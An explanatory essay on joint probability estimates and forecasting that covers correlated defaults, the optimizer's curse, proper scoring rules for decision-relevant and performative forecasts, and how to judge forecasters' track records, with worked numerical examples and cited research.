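If two events each have an even chance, the probability that both happen can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.5 if both events are "this coin lands heads", 0 if one is heads and the other is tails on the same toss, and 0.25 if they are heads on separate coins. A ticket that pays 100 if both events happen could therefore be worth anything from 0 to 50.

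The range for the loans is even wider in relative terms. If all you know is that each of the 100 loans has a 5% chance of default, the chance of 15 or more defaults could be anything from zero to one third. It would be zero if the number of defaults were always exactly five. It would be one third if there were a one-in-three chance that 15 randomly chosen loans defaulted, and otherwise none did. It can't be higher, because the average number of defaults would then exceed five.

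*From Pareto to Preference* (2026) gives an invented example in which two programs have identical results on each measure but differ in how often they meet every requirement at once. Each program runs three times:

| Run | First program: accuracy, delay, cost | Second program: accuracy, delay, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 2, 1 | 100%, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 100%, 3, 1 | 100%, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 50%, 1, 3 | 50%, 2, 1 |

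Both programs have the same three accuracies, delays and costs, in different combinations. A run succeeds if accuracy is at least 75%, cost is at most 2 and the delay is within a limit. With a delay limit of 1.5, the first program never succeeds and the second succeeds once. If the limit rises to 3.5, the first succeeds twice and the second still succeeds once, so the ranking reverses. At this limit, each program meets the accuracy requirement in two of its three runs, and also meets the cost requirement in two of three. The bounds therefore allow a success rate between one third and two thirds, and the two programs are at opposite ends of that range.

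### Why joint estimates matter for choosing films

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two models of a coin. The first treats each toss as independent, with a 2/3 chance of heads. The second gives a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give a 2/3 chance of heads on any toss, so scoring their predictions for a single toss can't distinguish them. But the chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first model and 1 in 3 under the second. A bet that the first two tosses will match has a 56% chance of winning under the first model and a 100% chance under the second.

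They then consider a service that recommends two films to a customer and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one of them. There are two equally likely types of customer:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first type enjoys it | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the second type enjoys it | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

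Films 3 and 4 have the highest individual chances of being enjoyed, but a customer of either type has a 0.27 × 0.50 = 13.5% chance of enjoying neither. A customer offered Films 1 and 2 will almost certainly enjoy one of them, because each film suits the customers who dislike the other.

Multiplying the average chances as if they were independent would still lead the service to choose the wrong pair, because it gives Films 1 and 2 a 75% chance of success and Films 3 and 4 about 86%. If the service instead wants the customer to enjoy as many films as possible on average, the payoffs add up and Films 3 and 4 are the right choice, with an average of about 1.23 enjoyable films compared with 1 for the other pair.

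The dependence here comes entirely from not knowing the customer's type. Once the type is known, enjoying one film doesn't change the chance of enjoying another. An expert can therefore need a joint estimate even when the outcomes don't influence each other.

### How accurate a joint estimate must be

A sufficiently accurate joint estimate is safe for any decision about the answers it covers. Wen and colleagues measure its error, *d*, by how much worse its expected logarithmic score is than that of the best joint estimate the evidence allows. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, someone who acts on the expert's joint estimate loses at most

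√(2*d*)

on average, compared with someone who acts on the best one.

To see why, let *v* be the largest difference between the two joint estimates' probabilities for any single event. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, using the expert's estimate changes an option's expected payoff by at most *v*. At worst, it makes the chosen option look better by *v* and the best option look worse by *v*, so the chosen option's expected payoff is at most 2*v* below the best option's. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, *v* is at most √(*d*/2), so this gap is at most √(2*d*).

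Suppose the expert assumes the 100 loans are independent when a recession is possible. Then *d* is about 4.4 and the bound is about 3, which guarantees nothing because no one can lose more than 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires *d* to be no more than 0.00125. Even if the loans are independent and the expert knows it, each estimate of around 5% would have to be within about 0.1 percentage points of the right value, because the errors on all 100 loans add up in *d*. The guarantee covers every possible decision, so a particular decision may need much less accuracy.

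### Decisions made one after another

Joint estimates also matter when someone can learn from one outcome before making the next decision. Suppose the first toss lands tails. The first model still gives heads a 2/3 chance on the second toss, but the second model gives it no chance. Before the first toss, the models differed only in their joint estimates for two or more tosses.

Wen and colleagues prove a related result about forecasters who can't store all their past data and instead update a summary after each outcome. If such a forecaster's future predictions, made one at a time, have a total expected logarithmic score within *ε* of the best possible, then the summary must retain all but *ε* of the information that the past data contained about the whole sequence of future outcomes. A forecaster who keeps only the current probability of heads can't tell which of the two coin models is right,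 so they can't know how to update after the next toss.

The difference is larger when the decision maker can choose what to learn. Another of their examples has *K* actions, and each attempt pays 1 or 0. All but one of the actions pay 1 half the time. The last action either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. The separate estimate for every action is therefore 50%.

The best plan is to try the last action first. If it gives a reward, you keep choosing it, and if it doesn't, you switch to another action. Over 100 attempts this earns 74.75 on average, whereas choosing an ordinary action every time earns 50. Someone who has only the separate estimates can't tell which action is worth testing. If they choose at random, they will need *K* attempts on average to find it. A joint estimate for two attempts at each action would be enough to identify it, because it would show that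 the last action always gives the same result twice.

The researchers also show how to use joint estimates in any problem of this kind. At each step, the decision maker uses the expert's joint estimate to simulate *τ* results for every action, infers a plausible success rate for each action from the simulation, and chooses the action with the highest rate. This is a version of a method called Thompson sampling. If the error of the joint estimate is never more than *ε* on average, the total expected loss over *T* steps, compared with always choosing the best action, is at most

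√(½*KT* ln *K*) + (*K*/√(2*τ*) + √(2*ε*))*T*.

The first term grows more slowly than *T*, so its contribution per step shrinks towards zero. The other terms, which come from simulating too few results and from errors in the joint estimate, don't shrink with time. With ten actions, the second term falls to 0.05 per step only if the expert can simulate 20,000 results for each action, although far fewer may be enough in practice.

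### How often correlation changes the ranking

People often choose among candidates that must meet several requirements. A drug developer, for example, may need an antibody that binds strongly to its target and doesn't stick to other things. Suppose antibody A has a 40% chance of meeting each of two requirements and antibody B has a 35% chance of meeting each. Multiplying the chances gives 16% for A and about 12% for B.

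But changes that help A meet one requirement may make it worse at the other. If the two measurements follow a normal distribution and B's are independent, B is the better candidate when the correlation between A's measurements is below about −0.25. At a correlation of −0.8, A has about a 3% chance of meeting both requirements.

Pelissier (2026), in *Probabilistic Output-Space Multimodal Alignment for Biological Foundation Models*, simulated how often such reversals happen, using normally distributed measurements with correlations from −0.85 to 0.85. When the correlation was near zero, multiplying the chances rarely ranked candidates differently from using their joint probabilities. At a correlation of −0.85, up to 20.0% of comparisons between candidates reversed, and up to 10.0% of first choices were confidently wrong. At 0.85, up to 23.7% of comparisons reversed. These figures depend on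 the simulation's thresholds and correlations, so they aren't estimates of how often people make this mistake.

Pelissier also analysed real antibodies. In one collection of 686, stronger binders tended to score worse on a measure of unwanted stickiness (the rank correlation between binding strength and low stickiness was −0.547). Only 5.4% met the full standard for binding and other properties.

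In a test on 27 sets of protein data, modelling such correlations slightly improved the Brier score for predicting whether several requirements would be met together, from 0.167 to 0.159. But Pelissier warns that correlations learned from one family of antibodies may not improve rankings in another. An expert who replaces an assumption of independence with a badly estimated correlation can make the decision worse.

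### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so the highest loses money only if many borrowers default together. Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P rated the highest tranches AAA, their top rating, which depends on an estimate of how likely many borrowers are to default together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

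An agency could have gone wrong by underestimating each borrower's chance of default or by underestimating how far defaults would happen together. The example of 100 loans shows how the two mistakes differ. Suppose the agency assumes that each loan has an independent 5% chance of default, and compare this with two ways in which it could be wrong:

| | Chance of 15 or more defaults | Chance of 25 or more defaults |
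|---|---|---|
| Agency's assumption: 5% each, independent | 0.014% | 1 in 55 billion |
| Wrong single rates: 10% each, independent | 7.3% | 0.0013% |
| Wrong dependence: 5% each, possible recession | 10.0% | 9.5% |

With either mistake, a tranche that fails at 15 defaults is far riskier than it seems. Doubling every default rate hardly affects a tranche that fails only at 25, but a possible recession still gives it a 9.5% chance of failure. Errors about dependence therefore matter most for the tranches that seem safest.

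Both mistakes could come from the same gap in the data. The agencies had little information on how high-risk mortgages performed, or how any mortgages performed when house prices stopped rising. In the loan example, someone with data only from years without a recession would see a default rate of 2% and no correlation between defaults. They would put the chance of 15 or more defaults at about 1 in 600 million. Correcting the default rate to 5% would raise this only to 1 in 7,400, while accounting for the possible recession would raise it to 1 in 10.

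Banks also pooled tranches from different mortgage securities and divided the payments into new tranches, creating collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Suppose there are 100 tranches, each of which fails if at least 15 of its own 100 loans default. If a recession would affect all the loans, each tranche has a 10% chance of failing, and nearly all of them fail together. Someone who knows each tranche's 10% chance of failing but assumes that the tranches are independent would put the chance of 30 or more failures at about 1 in 40 million, when it is actually 10%.

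*Credit Rating Crisis 2009* names reliance on statistical models that "failed to account for default correlation at a macroeconomic level" as one of the main causes of the ratings disaster, though it describes its evidence for this as anecdotal. It also finds that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which is consistent with issuers shopping for the highest rating. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so this can't explain most of the failures.

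Some of the errors in the ratings were added after the models had run. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the direct output of one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. The model's default rates and correlations could still have been wrong. Neither study measures how much of the failure came from wrong default rates and how much from wrong assumptions about dependence.

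### The 2016 US election

In the 2016 presidential election, forecasters who relied on much the same polls gave Hillary Clinton very different chances of winning. On election day, the website FiveThirtyEight gave her 71%, the *New York Times* 85%, the *Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium, an academic forecasting site, 99%. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, which nearly every state awards as a block. FiveThirtyEight expected Clinton to win 302 on average, and Princeton's most likely result was 323. The forecasts differed much more in the probability they gave of her falling below 270.

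An important reason forecasts of Hillary Clinton's chances in 2016 differed was how strongly forecasters expected polling errors to be correlated across states. If the errors were independent, polls would probably overestimate Clinton in some states and underestimate her in others, and her lead in electoral votes would be fairly safe. If polls everywhere reached too few of Donald Trump's supporters, she could lose many close states at once.

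FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 16.5% chance in Wisconsin, 21.1% in Michigan and 23.0% in Pennsylvania. If these outcomes had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been 0.8%. The separate estimates are consistent with any chance of winning all three up to 16.5%. FiveThirtyEight put that chance above 0.8% because it assumed in its model that polling errors in similar states would be related. Trump won all three, each by less than one percentage point.

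The size of the shared error can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a candidate leads by 2.2 points in the state that will decide the election, and the only uncertainty is a normally distributed polling error that affects every state equally. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the candidate has a 99.7% chance of winning. If the standard deviation is five times as large, at 4 points, the chance is 71%. Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton forecast, wrote after the election that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five.

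The models also differed in their estimates for single states. A forecaster who allows for a larger shared error will usually give less extreme probabilities for each state, because that error makes each result less certain. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about 29 times the probability of winning that Princeton did, so his victory is substantial evidence for FiveThirtyEight's estimate over Princeton's. But that evidence comes from one election, and the fifty state results don't provide fifty independent tests of how far polling errors move together.

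## Choosing between options by their estimates

Someone who compares the estimated risk of a nuclear strike in twenty cities and moves to the one with the lowest estimate will tend to pick a city whose risk the forecasters underestimated. An estimate can be low because the risk is low or because of an error, and choosing the lowest estimate makes both more likely. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if the errors on each option average out to zero.

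Suppose a company estimates the value of ten projects that are all worth the same, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 too high on average. With three projects the average excess is 0.85, and with two it is 0.56.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces these figures and gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. Let *V*₁ and *v*₁ be the estimated and true values of the chosen option, and let *V*₂ and *v*₂ be those of the option that is really best. Then

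*V*₁ − *v*₁ ≥ *V*₁ − *v*₂ ≥ *V*₂ − *v*₂.

The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate. The error on the best option, *V*₂ − *v*₂, averages zero, so the error on the chosen option averages zero or more.

The effect is smaller when the options differ a lot, because the best one then usually has the highest estimate. If three projects have true values 1 apart, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and the estimate for the project it picks is 0.54 too high on average. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper reported average overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation mistake that Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

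The option with the highest estimate may still be the best one available. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the "curse" is expecting too much from that option. For example, a company might identify its best action in each of several possible future situations, then average the estimated values of those actions to value the whole plan. Even if it chose sensibly in every situation, it will overvalue the plan.

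### Errors that all the options share

Errors on different options often have a common cause. Smith and Winkler mention a company that compares several ways of developing an oil field, all based on one estimate of how much oil is there. Suppose the errors on ten plans have a correlation of 0.5. We can split each error into a part that all the plans share and a separate part, each with half the variance. The shared part raises or lowers all ten estimates together, so it doesn't affect which plan has the highest estimate. The separate parts have a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 × 0.71 ≈ 1.09 on average.

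Correlated errors therefore make the top-ranked plan's estimate less biased and the ranking more reliable. But a shared error can still mislead the company about whether to develop the field at all. If the company has overestimated the amount of oil, every plan looks better than it is, and even the best one may lose money.

Comparing more plans does little to reveal this, because averaging their estimates doesn't remove an error that they share.

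### Why calibration on each option is not enough

The estimates in these examples are unbiased, meaning that for any given true value the errors average zero. Estimates are calibrated when, for any given estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. The ten equal projects have unbiased but badly calibrated estimates, since a project with an estimate of 1.5 is worth no more than one with an estimate of −1.5.

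Calibrating each option's estimates would remove the curse if the estimates for the other options held no further information about that option. When the options are related, the curse can persist. Suppose a company has two products that rely on the same new technology, so either both succeed or both fail, with a 50% chance of each. An expert assesses each product separately and always says 25% or 75%. Each product has a three-in-four chance of getting the 75% estimate if the products will succeed, and a one-in-four chance if they will fail. Given the outcome, the two estimates are independent. The estimates for each product are perfectly calibrated.

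| Estimates for the two products | How often this happens | Higher estimate | How often the products succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 31.25% | 75% | 90% |
| 75% and 25% | 37.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% and 25% | 31.25% | 25% | 10% |

The higher estimate averages 59.4%, but whichever product the company picks succeeds only half the time. When the higher estimate is 75%, the success rate is 68%.

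Suppose that launching a product costs 70 and success pays 100. A company considering only one product can trust the expert, and gains 5 on average when it launches at an estimate of 75%. A company that picks the product with the higher estimate, and launches it if that estimate is 75%, loses 1.8 on average, although it expects to gain 5. The estimates are calibrated over all cases but not over those in which the company selects the product, and that selection also depends on the expert's estimate for the other product.

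### Using all the estimates together

A company that looks at both estimates can do much better by launching only when both are 75%. It then gains 20 on average per launch. This applies Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to calculate each option's expected value given all the estimates and choose the option with the highest. The estimates fully determine the company's choice, so the chosen option is worth on average what the company expects given those estimates.

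The remedy can change which option is chosen, as well as how much it is expected to be worth, because picking the highest raw estimate favours options that the expert knows little about. Suppose the true values of projects are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mining project has an estimate of 2, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and a farming project has an estimate of 1, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. If the projects and errors are independent, the expected value of each project is its estimate divided by (1 + the variance of its error). That gives 2/5 = 0.4 for the mine and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for the farm, so the company should choose the farm.

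To make this calculation, the company must know how much true values vary, how large the error on each estimate tends to be, and how the values and errors depend on each other. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get this information. Part of it can come from the estimates themselves, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which *The optimizer’s curse* recommends. If ten estimates vary no more than their errors would explain, the projects probably have similar values, and the company should move all the estimates most of the way towards their average. But this method cannot detect an error that all ten estimates share, because a shared error doesn't affect how much they vary. And if the company with two products assumed that the products were unrelated, it would wrongly see no reason to adjust the 75%.

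Ben-Haim describes an alternative that doesn't need a probability distribution. The company sets a minimum acceptable value and works out how far wrong each project's estimate could be, as a multiple of its usual error, with the project still meeting the minimum. It then chooses the project with the larger margin. With a minimum of 0.5, the mine's margin is 0.75 and the farm's is 1, so the company chooses the farm. With a minimum of 0.9, the mine's margin is 0.55 and the farm's is 0.2, so it chooses the mine. The choice therefore depends on where the company sets the minimum.

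### Estimates for actions that nobody takes

Choosing an option also determines which estimates can be scored. Suppose a company must run either a radio campaign or a television campaign, and asks an expert how likely each is to reach a sales target. It will run the one with the higher estimate. Nobody will find out whether the other would have reached the target, so that estimate can't be scored.

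The expert can exploit this. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, in which the expert knows that one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%:

| Expert's report | Campaign the company runs | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
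|---|---|---|---|
| Radio 50%, television 25% (honest) | Radio | 50% | 0.25 |
| Radio 20%, television 25% | Television | 25% | 0.19 |

The false report gets the better score, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss, but it also halves the company's chance of success. The only scored estimate, 25% for television, is accurate, so an expert who did this many times would have a perfectly calibrated record.

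Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the only best policy if the company's choice follows with certainty from the report. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, explain why. Once an option has too low an estimate to be chosen, the expert can lower that estimate further without any effect on the score. But Othman and Sandholm did find a rule that removes the reward for steering the choice and makes honesty about the chosen option strictly best. For a company that always picks the option most likely to succeed, it pays the expert

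2*q* − *q*² if the chosen option succeeds, and −*q*² if it fails,

where *q* is the estimate for that option. This equals a bonus of 1 for success minus the Brier score. An honest expert who thinks the chosen option has probability *p* expects to earn *p*², which is 0.25 for the radio campaign and about 0.06 for television. The bonus gives the expert a stake in the company's success that outweighs the appeal of an easy prediction.

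### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash went on to describe all the proper scoring rules for any way of choosing between options, including random ones. They proved that a rule can make honest estimates for every option strictly best for the expert if each option always has some chance of being chosen.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* explains that a simple way to do this is to divide the ordinary score by the probability that the company would choose the option it ran. Suppose the company runs the campaign with the higher estimate 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The less favoured campaign is scored one time in twenty, but its score is then multiplied by twenty. The expert's expected total therefore includes the full Brier score for both campaigns, whichever one the company favours. Honest estimates give an expected total of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and reporting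 20% for radio raises it to 0.53.

To give the expert this reason to be honest, the company has to run the worse campaign one time in twenty, which lowers its chance of success by 1.25 percentage points. It could run the worse campaign only one time in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score by a thousand when it did, and a single result could outweigh everything else in the expert's pay. With many options, the multipliers grow further because the options share the small probability. The company must also keep its promise to carry out whichever option the draw selects, even if the expert reports that it would be disastrous. Few people would accept even a small chance of that for a dangerous operation or a military decision.

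### Paying for a recommendation

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that always follows the expert's recommendation and wants the expert to honestly recommend the best action and predict its results. They prove that, apart from the recommendation, payment can strictly reward honesty only about the action's expected payoff.

The reason is again that some actions are easier to predict than others. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely results, while a bad action always leads to the worst of them. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest expert expects to score 0.1 for predicting the result of the best action and 1 for the bad one. Any reward for getting the details right makes predictable actions more attractive to the expert, and will sometimes change the recommendation.

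All the proper payment schemes amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. For example, the company could sell the expert up to one whole share in tiny pieces, at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. An expert who recommends the radio campaign keeps buying until the price reaches 0.5, so the company learns that the chance of success is 50%. The half share costs 0.125 and is worth 0.25 on average, for an expected profit of 0.125. Recommending television would bring an expected profit of only 0.03. The expert's profits under this scheme are exactly half the payments under Othman and Sandholm's rule.

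When the only possible results are success and failure, a decision-maker can also work out the probability of success from the expected payoff. With more possible results, the expected payoff gives much less information about their probabilities. For example, the price at which an expert stops buying shares in a lending policy's average profit does not show how likely the policy is to cause bankruptcy.

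Boeken and colleagues found a way around this limit, but the company must be sure, before it hears from the expert, that the expected payoffs of its actions differ by at least a certain amount. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the expected payoffs of any two actions differ by more than 0.1, the company can pay the expert the payoff itself plus one tenth of an ordinary proper score that also lies between 0 and 1. The added score is too small to make a worse action attractive to the expert, and it rewards an accurate prediction of all the results of the chosen action.

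Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that if the company consults several experts, it generally must not let any of them profit from the failure of its project. This rules out bets against the project, which prediction markets depend on. Othman and Sandholm describe a market that puts two options' chances of success at 80% and 30%, and a trader who believes the right figures are 80% and 75%. The trader earns nothing by correcting the 30% to 75%, because the company will choose the other option and cancel bets on this one. If the trader raises the 30% to 81% instead, the company will choose the slightly worse option, and the trader expects to be paid because 81% is closer to 75% than 30% was.

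*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two experts compete, so that any score one gains, the other loses. If two equally accurate experts steer the company towards a more predictable action, their predictions improve equally, so neither gains on the other. The paper proves that the company can then get honest estimates and always take the best action, without choosing at random, and that only this kind of competition makes this possible. In a simple simulated environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer the decision.

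### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can influence the event directly, through the people who read it. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. A higher forecast frightens more readers into withdrawing. If the forecast is *p*, the chance of a run becomes

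*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast of 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run, and the same is true of forecasts of 60% and 90%. All three are honest, in the sense that they match what the forecaster believes after publishing them, and a forecaster who always gave any one of them would be calibrated.

The Brier score doesn't reward any of these forecasts most:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
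|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The expert gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is wrong, and it makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0 or 1. In a simpler model, the event's probability rises by *α* for each unit the forecast rises. If the best forecast under the Brier score is strictly between 0 and 1, its error is *α* times its distance from 50%. If *α* is 0.2, the error can reach nearly 10 percentage points.

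For yes-or-no questions, other scoring rules can reduce this error. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that remove the incentive to manipulate the outcome in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's effect on the event has a known limit, some proper rule brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously. The researchers describe paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

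Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. The right answers to these don't depend on what the forecaster says, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision.

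But only one of the two conditions will occur, so conditional forecasts raise the same problem as the advertising campaigns. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot guarantee honest conditional forecasts if the forecasts may influence the choice in any way. In some cases an expert can expect a better score by misreporting even the estimate that will be scored.

Their remedy for repeated decisions is to subtract the part of the score that comes from how unpredictable the event is. If an action leads to the event in a fraction *r* of *n* cases that all followed the same forecast *q*, the penalty for that action is

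(*r* − *q*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term corrects for the chance that a small sample gives a misleading frequency. An honest expert then expects a penalty of zero for both a coin toss and a near certainty, and so no longer gains by steering people towards predictable actions. The expert doesn't lose by steering them either, as long as the estimate for the chosen action is accurate. The method also needs at least two results for each action taken, so it cannot score advice on a decision that happens once.

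Another approach is to stop the forecaster from taking its own influence into account. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster that publishes a forecast, observes how often the event follows, and moves its next forecast to that frequency. In the bank example, this always leads to an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one. A forecaster that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. Both finish with perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.09, but bank runs are nine times as common with one as with the other.

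## What a track record shows about questions that were not scored

The superforecasters' Brier score on the sixteen Senate races of 2026 was 0.015 better than Polymarket's. Someone who wants to rely on the superforecasters for other questions first needs to know how often luck alone would produce a difference that large between two equally good forecasters.

Suppose two forecasters give a question the probabilities *q* and *q*′. Their squared errors differ by

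(*q* − *y*)² − (*q*′ − *y*)² = (*q* − *q*′)(*q* + *q*′ − 2*y*).

Only the outcome *y* is random, and its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the difference has a standard deviation of at most |*q* − *q*′|. *Who has the best probabilities?* applies this to whole tournaments. Over *N* independent questions, the gap between two average scores has a standard deviation of at most *δ*/√*N*, where *δ* is the typical difference between the two forecasters' probabilities. If the superforecasters and Polymarket typically differed by 10 percentage points, the standard deviation would be up to 0.025 over sixteen races, so a gap of 0.015 could easily be luck. Over 100 questions it would be at most 0.01, and a gap of more than 0.02 would be hard to explain by luck.

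Errors in probabilities have little effect on the score. On a coin toss, a forecaster who is wrong by 10 percentage points has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's, while luck moves the score on each toss up or down by 0.1. This forecaster has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 tosses and a 2% chance over 400. In a World Cup tournament described in the same paper, the winner finished 0.002 ahead after 64 matches and had probably been lucky.

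Luck could also explain the result of a summer 2026 tournament in which professional forecasters led AI programs by 0.26 points per question on the tournament's own scale. According to Wilson, if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 94% of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points, which was too much for luck to explain. The teams may still not be equal, since a real difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

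### Winning against many contestants

Winning against hundreds of others is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. On each question, each contestant randomly added their typical error to the true probability or subtracted it. In one-on-one contests, a contestant with a typical error of 10 percentage points won 78% of the time against one with an error of 15 points, and 92% of the time against one with an error of 20 points.

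Aldous then entered 300 contestants with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The best contestants all give nearly the right probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and a few of them happen to err in the direction of what occurs. If all 100 questions are coin tosses, a perfect forecaster always scores 0.25. A contestant who says 30% or 70% at random on each question scores 0.29 on average and has only about a 2% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. But with 100 such contestants, the chance that at least one of them beats the perfect forecaster is more than 80%.

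The result depends on how accurate the contestants are. When Aldous gave them errors of 15 to 45 points, the more accurate ones won more often, though the winner was still often outside the top few. He also points out that his contestants' errors are independent, whereas real contestants read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### The effective number of questions

The calculations so far also treat the questions as independent. If their outcomes share a common cause, a long record can contain much less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

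Let each question contribute a score difference with variance *σ*², and let every pair of differences have correlation *ρ*. Dividing the variance of their total by *N*² gives the variance of their average:

*σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*.

The average over *n* independent questions has variance *σ*²/*n*. The two are equal when

*n* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

This is the effective number of questions. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, it is 100/10.9, or about 9. As *N* grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ*, so at this correlation the effective number cannot exceed 10, however long the record is.

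| Correlation | 16 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 13.9 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Take a forecaster who says 60% for 100 events that each have a 50% chance. If the events are independent, this forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who says 50% every time. If the events have a correlation of 0.1, the forecaster's chance rises to about 38%, and thousands more questions of the same kind would hardly lower it.

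The correlation in the formula is between score differences, so it depends on the forecasts as well as the outcomes. If one forecaster always gives higher probabilities than the other, that forecaster will score better on every event in a run of related events that all happen. The effects of the common cause largely cancel if the same forecaster is higher on half the questions and lower on the rest. A record is therefore least reliable when one expert's probabilities have been consistently higher than the other's.

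Adding subjects to a track record helps more than adding questions on the same subjects. If every pair of 100 questions has a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 9 independent questions. That number rises to about 53 if the questions come from ten unrelated subjects, with ten questions on each and a correlation of 0.1 only within a subject.

### A cause that did not vary

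Using the formula requires knowing the correlation, which a record from a single period may not show. The lender in the earlier example faces a 10% chance of a recession each year. A loan has a 32% chance of default in a recession and a 2% chance otherwise. If one expert says 2% for every loan and another says 5%, then 5% is the right estimate before anyone knows whether a recession is coming.

In a year without a recession, the expert who says 2% gets the better Brier score, by 0.0009 on average. With 1,000 loans a year, that gap is more than three standard deviations, so this expert will almost certainly come out ahead. In a recession year the other expert leads by 0.0171, which outweighs 19 ordinary years. But there is a 35% chance of ten years without a recession, which would leave the lender with 10,000 scored loans that seem to show the wrong expert is better.

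Defaults in those ten years are independent, so the lender would see no sign of a problem, estimate a correlation of zero, and count 10,000 questions. Once we allow for possible recessions, the correlation between defaults on two loans in the same year is about 0.17. A year's 1,000 loans then count as about six independent questions, and all ten years count as about 58.

A longer record helps only if the conditions that affect the outcomes could vary over that period. To judge an expert's estimates for a recession, a lender would do better to look at a few loans from each of several recessions than at thousands from one boom.

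### Whether accuracy lasts

The best way to check whether forecasters were just lucky is to score them on a second set of questions. If a tournament's leaders had only been lucky, they would fall back towards the average in the next one. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in IARPA's first tournament, put its best performers, called superforecasters, into elite teams after each year. Aldous quotes its researchers' finding that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

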